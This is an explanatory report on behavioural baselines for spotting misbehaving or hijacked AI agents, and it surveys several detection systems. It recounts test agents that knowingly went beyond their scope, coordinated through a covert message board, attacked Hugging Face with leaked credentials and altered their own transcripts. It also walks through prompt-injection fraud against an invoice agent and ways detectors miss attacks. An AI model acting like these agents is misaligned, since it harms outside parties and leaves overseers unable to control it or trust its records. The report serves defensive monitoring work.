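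In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must write a working attack on a known weakness in a program. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

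Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they turned the package server into a message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, using credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses they found in its systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

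No outsider steered these agents. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. However, the agents gave each other assignments, and in nine of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. An agent that obeys text it finds on a message board looks much like a victim of prompt injection, and one could argue that the coordinator had no authority either. But it was another of OpenAI's own test agents. Although the agents were intruders to Hugging Face, the remedy at OpenAI was to stop the tests and change the training, not to find an intruder and lock them out.

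### What a baseline could have flagged

If OpenAI had kept a baseline of how its test agents used the package server, several acts should have stood out. Agents normally download packages from such a server. On 26 June they created two administrator accounts on it, which no package installation requires. They also wrote thousands of messages there, which was unusual both as an activity and in volume. Reaching the public internet was unusual too, although a simple rule forbidding it from these sandboxes would have flagged it without any record of past behaviour.

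Much of the rest might have looked normal. An agent assigned to attack software will probe programs and run exploits every day, so a baseline of that work would contain many of the actions that alarm an analyst elsewhere. Whether the agents looked unusual compared with others would have depended on the comparison group. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon took part. Participants were therefore typical of that group, but a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments.

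OpenAI did receive alarms. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning network ports in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July they investigated an outage and found the unauthorised administrator account. They rebuilt the server, but incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A better baseline might have produced more alarms, or earlier ones, but the problem in June was how staff interpreted an alarm they already had.

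The alarm that led to a full response came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool reported unusual calls to identity services. At first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face, which had detected the attack itself, confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted anomaly detection with the first sign of the attack. This is a point in favour of detecting unusual activity, though at the victim rather than at the agent.

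OpenAI says the monitor it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitor examines the models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, so OpenAI's claim supports judging these directly more than comparing them with past behaviour.

### When the attack comes before the baseline

A baseline takes whatever the agent did during recording as normal, a weakness that Gartner's analysts had already noted in profiles of users. Suppose that in March an attacker plants a false note in the invoice agent's memory, with a new account number for the paper supplier. The company starts to record in April. If $\pi$ is the share of recorded sessions that the attacker controls, the baseline describes the mixture

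$$(1-\pi)\,P + \pi\,Q$$

and not the harmless distribution $P$. In a month of about 1,300 sessions, four fraudulent payments make $\pi$ about 0.3%, which sounds negligible. But they are all the payments that the paper supplier should have received that month. For this supplier, the attacker's account is the only one in the record. When the clerk discovers the fraud in May and restores the correct account, the correction is what sets off the alarm.

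In this case there was never a clean period to go back to, unlike when a baseline gradually absorbs new behaviour after recording has begun. The events at OpenAI show how short a clean period can be, though they involved misconduct rather than a compromise. Agents left their first request for help on the package server on 12 May, during a training run. The model behind most of the later attack trained while the board was in use, and OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of its training runs. A baseline recorded in June would have included use of the board.

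Even the rebuilt server would have provided a clean baseline only briefly. The first run METR examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July and posted the first message on a new board that afternoon. METR judged that less than 5% of the non-message entries in the part of the server that became the main board looked like ordinary use. A detector trained on those entries would have treated misuse as normal.

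Recording more behaviour can't correct such a baseline. The defender needs either a fact from outside the agent's history, such as bank details the supplier has confirmed by telephone, or a review of the agent's memory and configuration before recording starts. Comparing the agent with other copies helps only if those copies don't load the same false note.

### From a deviation to a finding

A deviation is evidence that something about the session differs from the recorded past. The cause may be an intruder, a change in the work, a fault, or an agent that has exceeded its authority. How strongly a deviation $D$ points to a compromise $C$ depends on the ratio

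$$\frac{\Pr(D \mid C)}{\Pr(D \mid \text{no } C)}.$$

For the salary files the ratio is very large, because harmless sessions almost never open them. For work at night in the last week of December it is close to one, so an alarm provides almost no evidence of an attack, however unlikely the baseline rates that work. The ratio therefore depends on circumstances the baseline may not include, such as the date or a new contract.

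To establish a compromise, an investigator has to show that someone without authority caused the action. In the case of the changed bank account, the useful facts are the hidden line in the invoice, the lack of any such request from the accounts staff, and the supplier's statement that it never changed banks. The supplier's statement matters most. It shows that the payment was wrong even if the baseline raised no alarm, and the company may well learn of the fraud only when the supplier complains about an unpaid bill.

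The hidden line might have had no effect. Gong and colleagues checked for this by running each task without the injection and discounting any deviation that still occurred. An investigator could do the same by removing the suspect line from a copy of the session and rerunning the task with simulated tools to see whether the payment goes to the old account. This would take several runs because a model can behave differently each time.

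Investigators also need to know that the agent's transcript is accurate. METR found that agents had altered some recorded tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the alterations it noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Comparing the transcript with the operating system's record is a useful check.

An agent's motive is harder to establish than its actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from which the company inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes a search for solutions. METR, which had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face could close the breach without knowing the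 motive, but OpenAI needed to know it to change the agents' training.

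## Baselines of tool use and data access

The third premise is that an agent's normal behaviour is regular enough for a description of it to help identify unusual behaviour. The simplest baselines count an agent's actions without regard to their order. They track how often the agent uses each tool and what data it reads, changes or sends. The same agent can look steady by one count and erratic by another, so whether the premise holds depends on what the defender counts and which past sessions they use for comparison.

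### What to count

Most measurements come straight from the trace. For the invoice agent they might look like this, with invented figures.

| Measurement | Usual | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools | The same four | A tool that exports the whole vendor register |
| How often | One mail per invoice | Seven mails for one invoice |
| Kind of argument | Payments of 50 to 20,000 euros | A payment of 95,000 euros |
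| Records and fields | Name and bank details of the supplier on the invoice | Tax numbers of suppliers with no open invoice |
| Number of records | About 60 a day | 210 in a day |
| Sensitivity | Business contacts and account numbers | Salaries |
| Destination | The ledger and the clerk's mailbox | A private mail address |

The measurements needed depend on the type of agent. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), suggests measuring outgoing mail and look-ups across customers for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and joins between tables for a data analysis agent. AWS warns that generic thresholds produce false alarms or missed detections because normal patterns differ so much between types of agent.

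A detector can't compare the raw arguments of tool calls. Every invoice has a new number and most have a new amount, so every session would contain something new. Defenders have to group the values first, for example by reducing an email address to its domain, a file to its folder and an amount to a range. Groups that are too broad put attacks together with normal activity, while groups that are too narrow still make nearly everything look new.

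An agent's trace usually doesn't record how sensitive the data is, so a company has to label its data beforehand, for instance by marking salary and bank fields as confidential. Without labels, a detector that counts records would score reading one salary file as a smaller event than reading sixty supplier names.

What a baseline can detect also depends on what it counts. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that a single transfer of $4,800 is normal, while five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay under a reporting limit. A baseline of individual amounts would pass all five, but one that counts transfers per destination could flag them.

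### First uses and unusual counts

The simplest score records whether the agent has used a tool before. It needs no statistics, and an analyst can understand the alarm at once. A first use means more the longer the defender has been watching. If the agent has not used a tool in $n$ sessions, and the sessions are independent and alike, its true rate of use is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 30 sessions without a use, the agent could still normally use the tool in up to about 10% of sessions. After 10,000, the limit is about 0.03%.

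For quantities, the usual score is the distance from the average in standard deviations,

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the new count, $\mu$ the mean of past counts and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. A detector might raise an alarm when $z$ exceeds 3. This works well when counts cluster around the mean, but the work of many agents comes in bursts.

Suppose the invoice agent looks up 60 vendor records on each of 19 ordinary working days. On the last working day of the month it also checks the whole register of 400 suppliers, which makes 460. The mean is then 80 and the standard deviation about 87. One quiet Tuesday, an injected instruction makes the agent copy 150 extra records, for a total of 210. The score is

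$$z = \frac{210 - 80}{87} \approx 1.5,$$

and no alarm follows. The honest check at the end of the month scores 4.4 and sets one off. A single busy day has stretched the standard deviation so far that the detector misses the theft and flags the routine.

The defender can fix this case by keeping separate baselines for ordinary days and month ends, or by using software that learns the pattern. AWS recommends its own anomaly detection service, which adjusts the expected range to normal variation instead of using a fixed threshold. Such software can learn a monthly burst only after recording several. An attacker who copies the 150 records on the day of the check would also be much harder to notice, because the agent reads hundreds of records that day.

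### Comparing two mixes of tools

A change may be spread over several tools, so that no single count looks extreme. A detector can then compare the whole mix, meaning the share of calls that goes to each tool. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the usual shares are $p_k$ and the session's shares are $q_k$, the midpoint for each tool is $m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2$ and the divergence is

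$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}.$$

It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 bit, its maximum, when they have no tool in common.

The invoice agent makes the same four calls in every session, so its mix of calls barely varies. Suppose another company's agent handles invoices in batches and mails the clerk one summary at the end. A typical batch takes 20 calls: eight to read documents, six to look up vendors, five to post entries and one to send mail. In one session the agent makes six calls to read documents, four to look up vendors, three to post entries and seven to send mail.

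| Tool | Usual share | This session | Midpoint | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.0052 |
| Look up vendor | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0073 |
| Post ledger entry | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.0091 |
| Send mail | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.0913 |

The total is about 0.113 bits, and mail accounts for four fifths of it, which gives an analyst a place to start.

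Whether 0.113 is high depends on how much the score varies in harmless sessions. If the agent drew 20 calls at random from its usual mix, the score would average about 0.03 bits. Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, sets the threshold for a related measure by simulation. It draws 5,000 artificial windows of 200 calls from the baseline, scores each one and picks the value that only 0.5% exceed. The simulation treats every call as independent, but a real agent may retry a failed tool five times in a row. Such repeats make its mix of calls vary more than the simulated one, so harmless sessions will cross the threshold more often than planned.

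A threshold from another system is no substitute. *Qualixar OS* (2026) describes software for coordinating agents that uses the same divergence, with a threshold of 0.877, to check whether the scores given by AI judges have changed. The session with seven mails would fall far below that threshold. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the divergence can't exceed 0.693, so no session could set off the alarm.

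Comparing mixes is useful because an agent's mix of actions can change a great deal without the agent doing anything forbidden. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that such a shift can occur without triggering any enforcement rule, and illustrates this with a simulated agent by comparing the first 50 of its 300 actions with the last 50.

In the earlier fraud example, hidden text gives a new bank account for a supplier. The batch agent reads eight documents, looks up six vendors, posts five entries and sends one email. One of the five entries pays the attacker. Every $q_k$ equals its $p_k$ and therefore its $m_k$, so every logarithm is zero and so is the divergence. The session looks more normal than most harmless ones, which differ from the average by chance. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), on the governance of AI agents in finance, likewise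 warns that its own version of the measure "may miss harms that preserve the chosen marginals", meaning the shares selected for monitoring.

The formula can register the fraud if the defender divides payments into those to a known account and those to a new one. If 0.2% of payments usually go to a new account, a batch in which one payment in five does so scores about 0.10 bits. But somebody has to think of counting new accounts before the fraud happens, and a plain rule that reports every new account would then do as well.

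### Rare tools and smoothing

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also poor at detecting a single use of a new tool. Suppose the batch agent replaces one call to read a document with its first call to export the vendor register. The session scores about 0.026 bits, slightly less than an ordinary session scores by chance, even though that one call might be the whole attack.

RiskGate uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reacts much more strongly:

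$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

This score divides the session's share by the baseline's share rather than by a midpoint. If the baseline has no record of a tool, $p_k$ is zero and a single call to that tool makes the score infinite. The detector would then react the same way whether the tool was absent from ten baseline calls or ten thousand.

Smoothing avoids this by pretending that the agent has already used every available tool a small number of times. With $n_k$ past calls to tool $k$, $N$ calls in all, $K$ tools and a constant $\alpha$, the estimated share is

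$$p_k = \frac{n_k + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}.$$

The longer an agent has gone without using a tool, the more a use of it adds to the score. With five tools and $\alpha = 1$, an export tool that the agent has never used gets a share of 1/105, a little under 1%, after 100 recorded calls, and one use among 20 calls adds 0.12 bits. After 10,000 recorded calls without the tool, its share is about 0.01% and the same use adds 0.45 bits.

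The constant must be chosen carefully when an agent has access to many tools it doesn't use, as often happens when someone connects it to a large MCP server. With four tools in use, 50 idle ones and 100 recorded calls, $\alpha = 1$ assigns almost a third of expected calls to the idle tools. An attacker could then use several of them without raising the score much. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduces that share to about 0.5%.

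### MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in a framework for supervising agents while they run. The framework's drift detector keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues, recording how often tool calls and other events occur and some features of their order. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare current frequencies with the baseline.

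For quantities such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks recent and past values together and checks whether the recent ones tend to be higher or lower than chance would explain. Because the test uses ranks, one huge past value can't stretch the scale as it did for the vendor look-ups. Ranking also makes the test poor at detecting a single theft, because an agent that suddenly reads 10,000 records gets the same top rank as one that reads 461. The test is better suited to detecting a lasting change over many sessions.

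In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a compliance agent starts sending fewer alerts, although its stated goal is still to monitor trading thresholds. No single missing alert breaks a rule, but the alert frequency departs from the baseline for that goal. MI9 treats this departure as a risk factor that may lead to closer monitoring or human review, not as a violation.

MI9's headline results, a detection rate of 99.81% and a false-positive rate of 0.0121% over 1,033 scenarios, make the evidence for it look much stronger than it is. No agent did any real work in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, generated the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the governance logs, and a language model calculated the results from those logs. The "false-positive rate" is the share of detections that were false alarms (one minus the precision), rather than the share of harmless sessions that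 raise an alarm. Having only 362 attack-free scenarios, about a third of the test set, also lowers this figure.

More importantly for the third premise, Wang and colleagues do not test the drift detector on its own. MI9 also checks permissions and enforces fixed rules about the order of events, and those parts may have made most of the detections. The logs are simulated, so they can't be used to measure how much a real agent varies between harmless sessions. Wang and colleagues accept that the framework needs validation in live use, where they expect behaviour to be more complex and less predictable. RiskGate has no quantitative evaluation yet, as Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge.

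### Whose normal

The quality of a score depends on the past sessions used for comparison. The most obvious choice is the agent's own history. An Exabeam executive argues for this in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, because patterns learned from people's behaviour mislead when applied to software. Exabeam sells such baselines, but the observation is sound. An employee who signs in at 3 a.m. may deserve a call, but an agent may work all night, every night, and contact dozens of services within seconds.

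When an agent has little history, the history of similar agents is useful. If the company installs a fifth copy of the invoice agent, the other four provide a baseline from the first day. But a group's average may not match any of its members. If two copies send no mail and two send ten messages a session, a group mean of five would make all four look abnormal.

When an agent works for many people, a shared baseline can hide misuse. A coding assistant may read SSH keys every day for the engineer who runs the servers and never for a designer. The shared baseline treats reading keys as normal, so a hijacked designer session that reads them gets a low anomaly score. A separate baseline for each user would catch it, but that baseline has to describe what the agent does for the user, not the user's own habits. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* notes that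 an agent may properly use a system that the person who assigned the task never opens.

The remaining choice is to compare a session with earlier sessions of the same task. Suppose the company gives the invoice agent a second job, answering suppliers' questions by email. In a month it processes 1,200 invoices, answers 100 questions and checks the register once. Then hidden text in an invoice makes it send the vendor list to an outside address. About one in 13 of all the sessions includes email to someone outside the company, so the message hardly stands out. None of the 1,200 invoice sessions does, which puts the true rate for that task below one in 400 and makes the message at least 30 times as unusual as it is among all sessions.

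Comparing a session with others that had the same task only works if the task label is trustworthy. If the agent declares its own goal, an attacker can use injected text to make it declare that it is answering a question before it sends data out, and the detector will compare the session with the wrong group. MI9 partly addresses this by checking a declared change of goal against the agent's behaviour and outside context before adopting a new baseline. It is safer to take the label from the original request, recorded before the agent reads any untrusted content.

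### Too few sessions

Dividing the session history by task leaves less data for each baseline. If a company splits $N$ sessions evenly among $G$ tasks, each task has $N/G$ sessions, and the uncertainty of every estimated share grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{G}$. With 20 tasks, that factor is about 4.5. Sessions are rarely spread so evenly, and the rarest tasks have the least certain baselines. By the $3/n$ rule, a defender needs about 3,000 sessions without an event to conclude that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions.

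| Sessions used for comparison | Number a month | Time to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,301 | 2.3 months |
| Invoices | 1,200 | 2.5 months |
| Suppliers' questions | 100 | 2.5 years |
| Register checks | 1 | 250 years |

The sharper baseline has almost no drawback for invoices. The register check will never have a useful baseline of its own, even though it is the task in which the agent reads every supplier's details. Grouping by user as well divides the sessions into still smaller groups.

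A compromise is to mix a group's baseline with the overall one and shift the weight as data arrives. RiskGate does this for segments such as standard and gold customers, but the formula would serve for tasks as well:

$$q_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda\, q_{\mathrm{group}} + (1-\lambda)\, q_{\mathrm{all}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\mathrm{group}}}{N_{\mathrm{group}} + \kappa}.$$

For tool calls, Marín and Chaudhary set $\kappa$ to 300, so a group's own data gets half the weight when it has 300 recorded calls. They describe the value as a heuristic that each company should check on its own data. Suppose a new task has 60 recorded calls, 35% of them mail, while mail makes up 5% of calls overall. Then $\lambda$ is 1/6 and the expected share of mail is 10%. The new task will look suspicious for a while only because it differs from the old ones, but less so than under the overall baseline.

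Wang and colleagues suggest similar measures for a new agent. MI9 borrows a baseline from similar goals where it can, starts with conservative thresholds that it refines as confidence grows, and falls back on general anomaly detection when it has too little data. Borrowing a baseline assumes that the goals really are similar. With strict thresholds, the defender has to investigate much of the agent's ordinary work, but loosening them leaves the agent poorly monitored in its first weeks.

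Some agents do not run long enough to establish a baseline of their own. Help Net Security reports that a software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. An agent created for one job starts with no history and does not run again after it finishes. The security team may see its network traffic without being able to tell which agent produced it. The only baseline available is that of the program that creates such agents, or of earlier agents with the same instructions and tools. If the program writes new instructions each time, even this baseline may not be very useful.

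Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Established testing needs the range of behaviour to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though it doesn't need a list of every possible behaviour. Agents make this condition harder to meet because they choose their own sources, use tools and carry memory between sessions. Richard and colleagues therefore expect part of the evidence to come from monitoring after deployment, including new baselines. But a baseline is also a sample, so the same condition applies to it. The invoice agent probably meets the condition because it has only four tools and one procedure, but an assistant that anyone in the company can ask for anything may not, however long the defender records it.

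### What security teams report

There is little public evidence on how well companies manage this. In November 2026, the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a product that establishes a baseline for each AI tool and agent, as Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* reported in July.

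Abnormal AI announced that 46% of respondents called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for AI agents. According to Help Net Security, about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. That leaves few in the middle, which is odd because one would expect companies to acquire this skill gradually.

Other answers are hard to reconcile with the 46%. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisations. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as service accounts and agents, than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for users' sign-ins, while only about half kept them for agents.

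The answers may contradict one another less than they seem to. The 87% refers to baselining in general, and a company can do it thoroughly for its staff and not at all for its agents. The half without a baseline for agents may also largely overlap with the 46% who call themselves ineffective, in which case the headline figure has more to do with companies that haven't tried than with companies that tried and found agents too irregular to baseline. The 72% is harder to explain, unless respondents were thinking of service accounts that run the same backup every night.

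These figures are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and none measures how many attacks a baseline caught. Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies struggle because they lack an inventory of their agents and rules for governing them. She advises companies to list their agents and give each an owner, who would help define its normal behaviour.

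## Baselines of action sequences and data flow

A count of tool calls ignores their order. An agent that normally checks a document and then sends it could reverse the two steps without changing any count. A sequence baseline describes which actions follow which, and a data-flow baseline describes where the agent got the values it acts on. Both can expose attacks that counts miss. But a more detailed baseline also captures more variation among harmless sessions, which makes the third premise harder to meet.

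### Short runs of system calls

A program that needs to open a file or start another program asks the operating system to do it through a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) used the order of these calls to describe a program's normal behaviour, which they called its "self". They slid a short window along a recording of the program's calls and stored every pair within the window, with the distance between them. To check a new run, they slid the window along it and counted the pairs missing from the store. In their worked example, changing one call in a run of eight produced four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

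Forrest and colleagues ran their main test on sendmail, a Unix program that delivers mail. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal uses, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs. In a recording of 10,000 calls, hardly any new pairs appeared after the first 3,000. They attribute this regularity to most programs having static code that makes system calls at fixed places.

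Attacks disturbed the pattern, though sometimes only slightly. With a window of six calls, 4.1% of the comparisons failed during an attack that added text to a protected file, and 0.3% failed during one that used an obsolete mail address to overwrite files. The figure was 1.8% for a harmless error in which two accounts forwarded mail back and forth. Any threshold low enough to catch the overwriting attack would also have flagged this error. The researchers set no threshold, and they had not yet recorded a mail server in everyday use. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later traced programs in live use as well, for *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

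The method transfers easily to tool calls. Whole windows of three calls are easier to read than pairs, and an ordinary session of the invoice agent contains two: "read invoice, look up vendor, post entry" and "look up vendor, post entry, send mail". Suppose the agent can also search personnel files, and hidden text in an invoice makes it mail out salary data. The window "read invoice, search personnel files, send mail" isn't in the record, so the detector raises an alarm.

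A list of known tools would have caught that session too, because the agent had never used the search tool. Checking the order of actions helps when the agent has used every tool before. If the agent mails a supplier's bank details to a stranger without posting anything, the session is "read invoice, look up vendor, send mail". This window is new, although the agent uses all three tools every day. But a harmless fault can also create a new window. When the vendor look-up times out and the agent retries, the record shows "read invoice, look up vendor, look up vendor".

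### When an agent plans for itself

The model chooses an agent's next call at every step, so the agent's code doesn't determine it. With $K$ tools there are $K^3$ possible windows of three calls, which is 64 for the invoice agent's four tools and 27,000 for an agent with 30. Most of these windows make no sense, but an agent that plans freely may legitimately produce thousands of them.

Steps that don't depend on one another add a great deal to this variety, because the agent can take them in any order. One agent studied in research on this problem directs patients to clinics. It interprets the patient's symptoms with two tools and then consults one or more of 18 departments. There are 18 possible sequences for a patient who needs one department, 306 for two departments and 4,896 for three, all legitimate. A record of a thousand sessions would contain only a small share of them.

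A defender can estimate from an agent's own traces how serious the problem is. If the record contains $N$ windows, and $N_1$ of them occur exactly once, a standard estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives

$$\Pr(\text{next window is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Suppose a coding agent's record has 10,000 windows, of which 1,500 occur only once. The next window has a 15% chance of being new. If windows are independent, a session of 20 windows has a 96% chance of containing at least one new window, so an alarm for every new window would be useless. Suppose the invoice agent's 10,000 sessions contain 20,000 windows, of which only ten occur once. The next window has a 0.05% chance of being new, so a session with the average two windows has about a 0.1% chance of containing a new one.

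It is an open question how many agents are that regular. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) argue that because companies build agents for specific uses, the same patterns of tool use and data dependence recur, even though the model could combine its tools in any way. They designed their system for agents with one specific use, such as an email assistant, and not for general assistants such as Alexa.

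### Rules learned from harmless traces

The detector *TraceAegis* (2025), by Liu, Ruan and colleagues, handles harmless reordering by breaking each session into smaller units. It reads a gateway's log of tool calls, including their inputs and outputs, and does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It uses harmless sessions to arrange the tools in levels. Tools that the agent has called in either order share a level, and a tool that acts on another tool's result goes one level below that tool.

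In the clinic agent, the two symptom tools occupy the top two levels and the departments share the third. A visit to two departments therefore becomes two units, each consisting of the symptom tools and one department. This reduces the 5,220 possible sequences for patients who need up to three departments to 18 units.

A language model then summarises the conditions under which each kind of unit occurred. If past sessions sent patients with knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as grounds for that referral. TraceAegis flags any new session that contains an unknown unit. If all the units are known, it checks the conditions, so it can raise an alarm when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

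Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated agents, the clinic agent and one that submits purchase requests for a car maker. For each, they generated 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained a sequence that harmless sessions never produced, and the other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, recall was 96.3% for the clinic and 93.3% for purchasing. False-positive rates, calculated from the published precision figures, were about 3% and 7%. These rates depend heavily on the model, and the clinic's rises to about 36% with Gemma-3-27B.

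The same experiment shows the value of splitting sessions into units. Liu and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which reaches 1 only if both are perfect. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 on the clinic traces without a baseline and 0.965 with TraceAegis. When the researchers removed the levels, the rules described whole sequences and mixed several kinds of visit in one rule. The score then fell to 0.756, lower than with no baseline.

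The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a vulnerability-detection agent at a technology company, where an internal team staged attacks. The agent normally works in five stages. In the fourth it verifies the code by running it, and in the fifth it writes a report. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write the report before the verification. Each stage still occurred once, so counting the stages would not have revealed the change. TraceAegis detected 132 of the team's 140 abnormal sequences, a recall of 94.3%, but recall doesn't measure false alarms.

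*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) proposes Praetor, a firewall for agents with structured workflows. Praetor represents normal behaviour as an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. For the invoice agent, the states could be "started", "invoice read", "vendor found", "entry posted" and "finished". In the state "invoice read", the only permitted call would be the vendor look-up. An automaton can take account of more history than a window of three calls. For example, it can permit a confirmation only after a ledger entry, however many other calls the agent makes in between.

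Praetor also checks the arguments of each call using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This check can accept new wording that resembles past wording. It works better for email subject lines than for bank account numbers, because two account numbers that differ by one digit are almost the same as text but can belong to different people.

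An attacker who knows the permitted moves can try to build a harmful session from those moves alone. According to the blog post *Behavioral Firewalls for AI Agents*, Dang tested this with 1,000 chains that join fragments of harmless calls to serve a malicious goal, and with attackers who have partial access to the harmless traces. Of the eleven works that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor was evaluated against attackers who adapt to the detector.

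### Distance from past sessions

An automaton either accepts or rejects a session. For an agent whose sessions rarely repeat exactly, a score for how far a session is from past ones may be more useful.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, computes such a score with a recurrent autoencoder. This neural network reads a session step by step, compresses it into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from them. It learns to rebuild sessions like those in its training data, so a large error suggests an unusual sequence. A second network turns the user's task into 128 numbers as well. Training moves each task close to its own session and away from other sessions, which makes the distance between them a measure of whether the plan suits the task. The two objectives form a single quantity that training minimises:

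$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

where the first term measures the fit between task and session and the second the error in rebuilding the steps.

Advani trained the model on 5,752 good sessions from two public datasets that cover many kinds of work. It therefore models plausible plans in general, and a company would have to retrain it to get a baseline for one agent. For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three out-of-place steps into good sessions, such as a search for new applications in a request about a phone contract. The detector caught 91% of the altered sessions, and its precision implies a false-positive rate of about 5%. It also caught 86% of 3,802 abnormal traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Those two collections contain no harmless traces, so they can't be used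 to measure the false-positive rate.

The evidence that order helps is mixed. Standard methods that average all the steps of a session, which discards their order, reached an F1 of at most 0.69. But Advani's network scored only 0.75 on the validation data when trained just to rebuild sequences, compared with 0.82 when trained just to match sessions with tasks. Training it on both raised the score to 0.92, so order was useful in addition to the task. Performance also fell with length, from 0.96 for sessions of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more, because the 128 numbers that represent a session can't hold all the detail of a long one. Long but harmless work is therefore more likely to look abnormal.

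Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, represent a session as a graph. Each step is a point, and arrows show which step came before which, which agent delegated work to another, and which result a later step used. One neural network encodes what the steps are and another encodes how they connect. Skynet sorts the encodings of harmless sessions into 150 groups, and scores a new session $G$ by its squared distance from the nearest group centre:

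$$S(G) = \min_{1 \le k \le 150} \lVert z(G) - c_k \rVert^2,$$

where $z(G)$ is the encoding of the session and $c_k$ the centre of group $k$. The alarm threshold is a high percentile of the scores of harmless sessions, so the defender can choose a target false-positive rate without any examples of attacks. When Zhang and colleagues used one group instead of 150, recall fell by about a third. Harmless sessions evidently fall into many different patterns, and an average of all of them describes few of them well.

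After training on 4,494 harmless sessions, the system raised false alarms on five of 562 others, a false-positive rate of 0.89%. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own setup of TraceAegis on the same harmless data, and its false-positive rate was 3.38%. The table shows the recall of both systems on three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Abnormal sessions | Skynet | TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
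| Agent-SafetyBench, adversarial behaviour | 111 | 100% | 96.4% |
| AgentErrorBench, faults without an attacker | 200 | 100% | 94.5% |
| ATBench, a broad mixture of risks | 497 | 82.7% | 34.6% |

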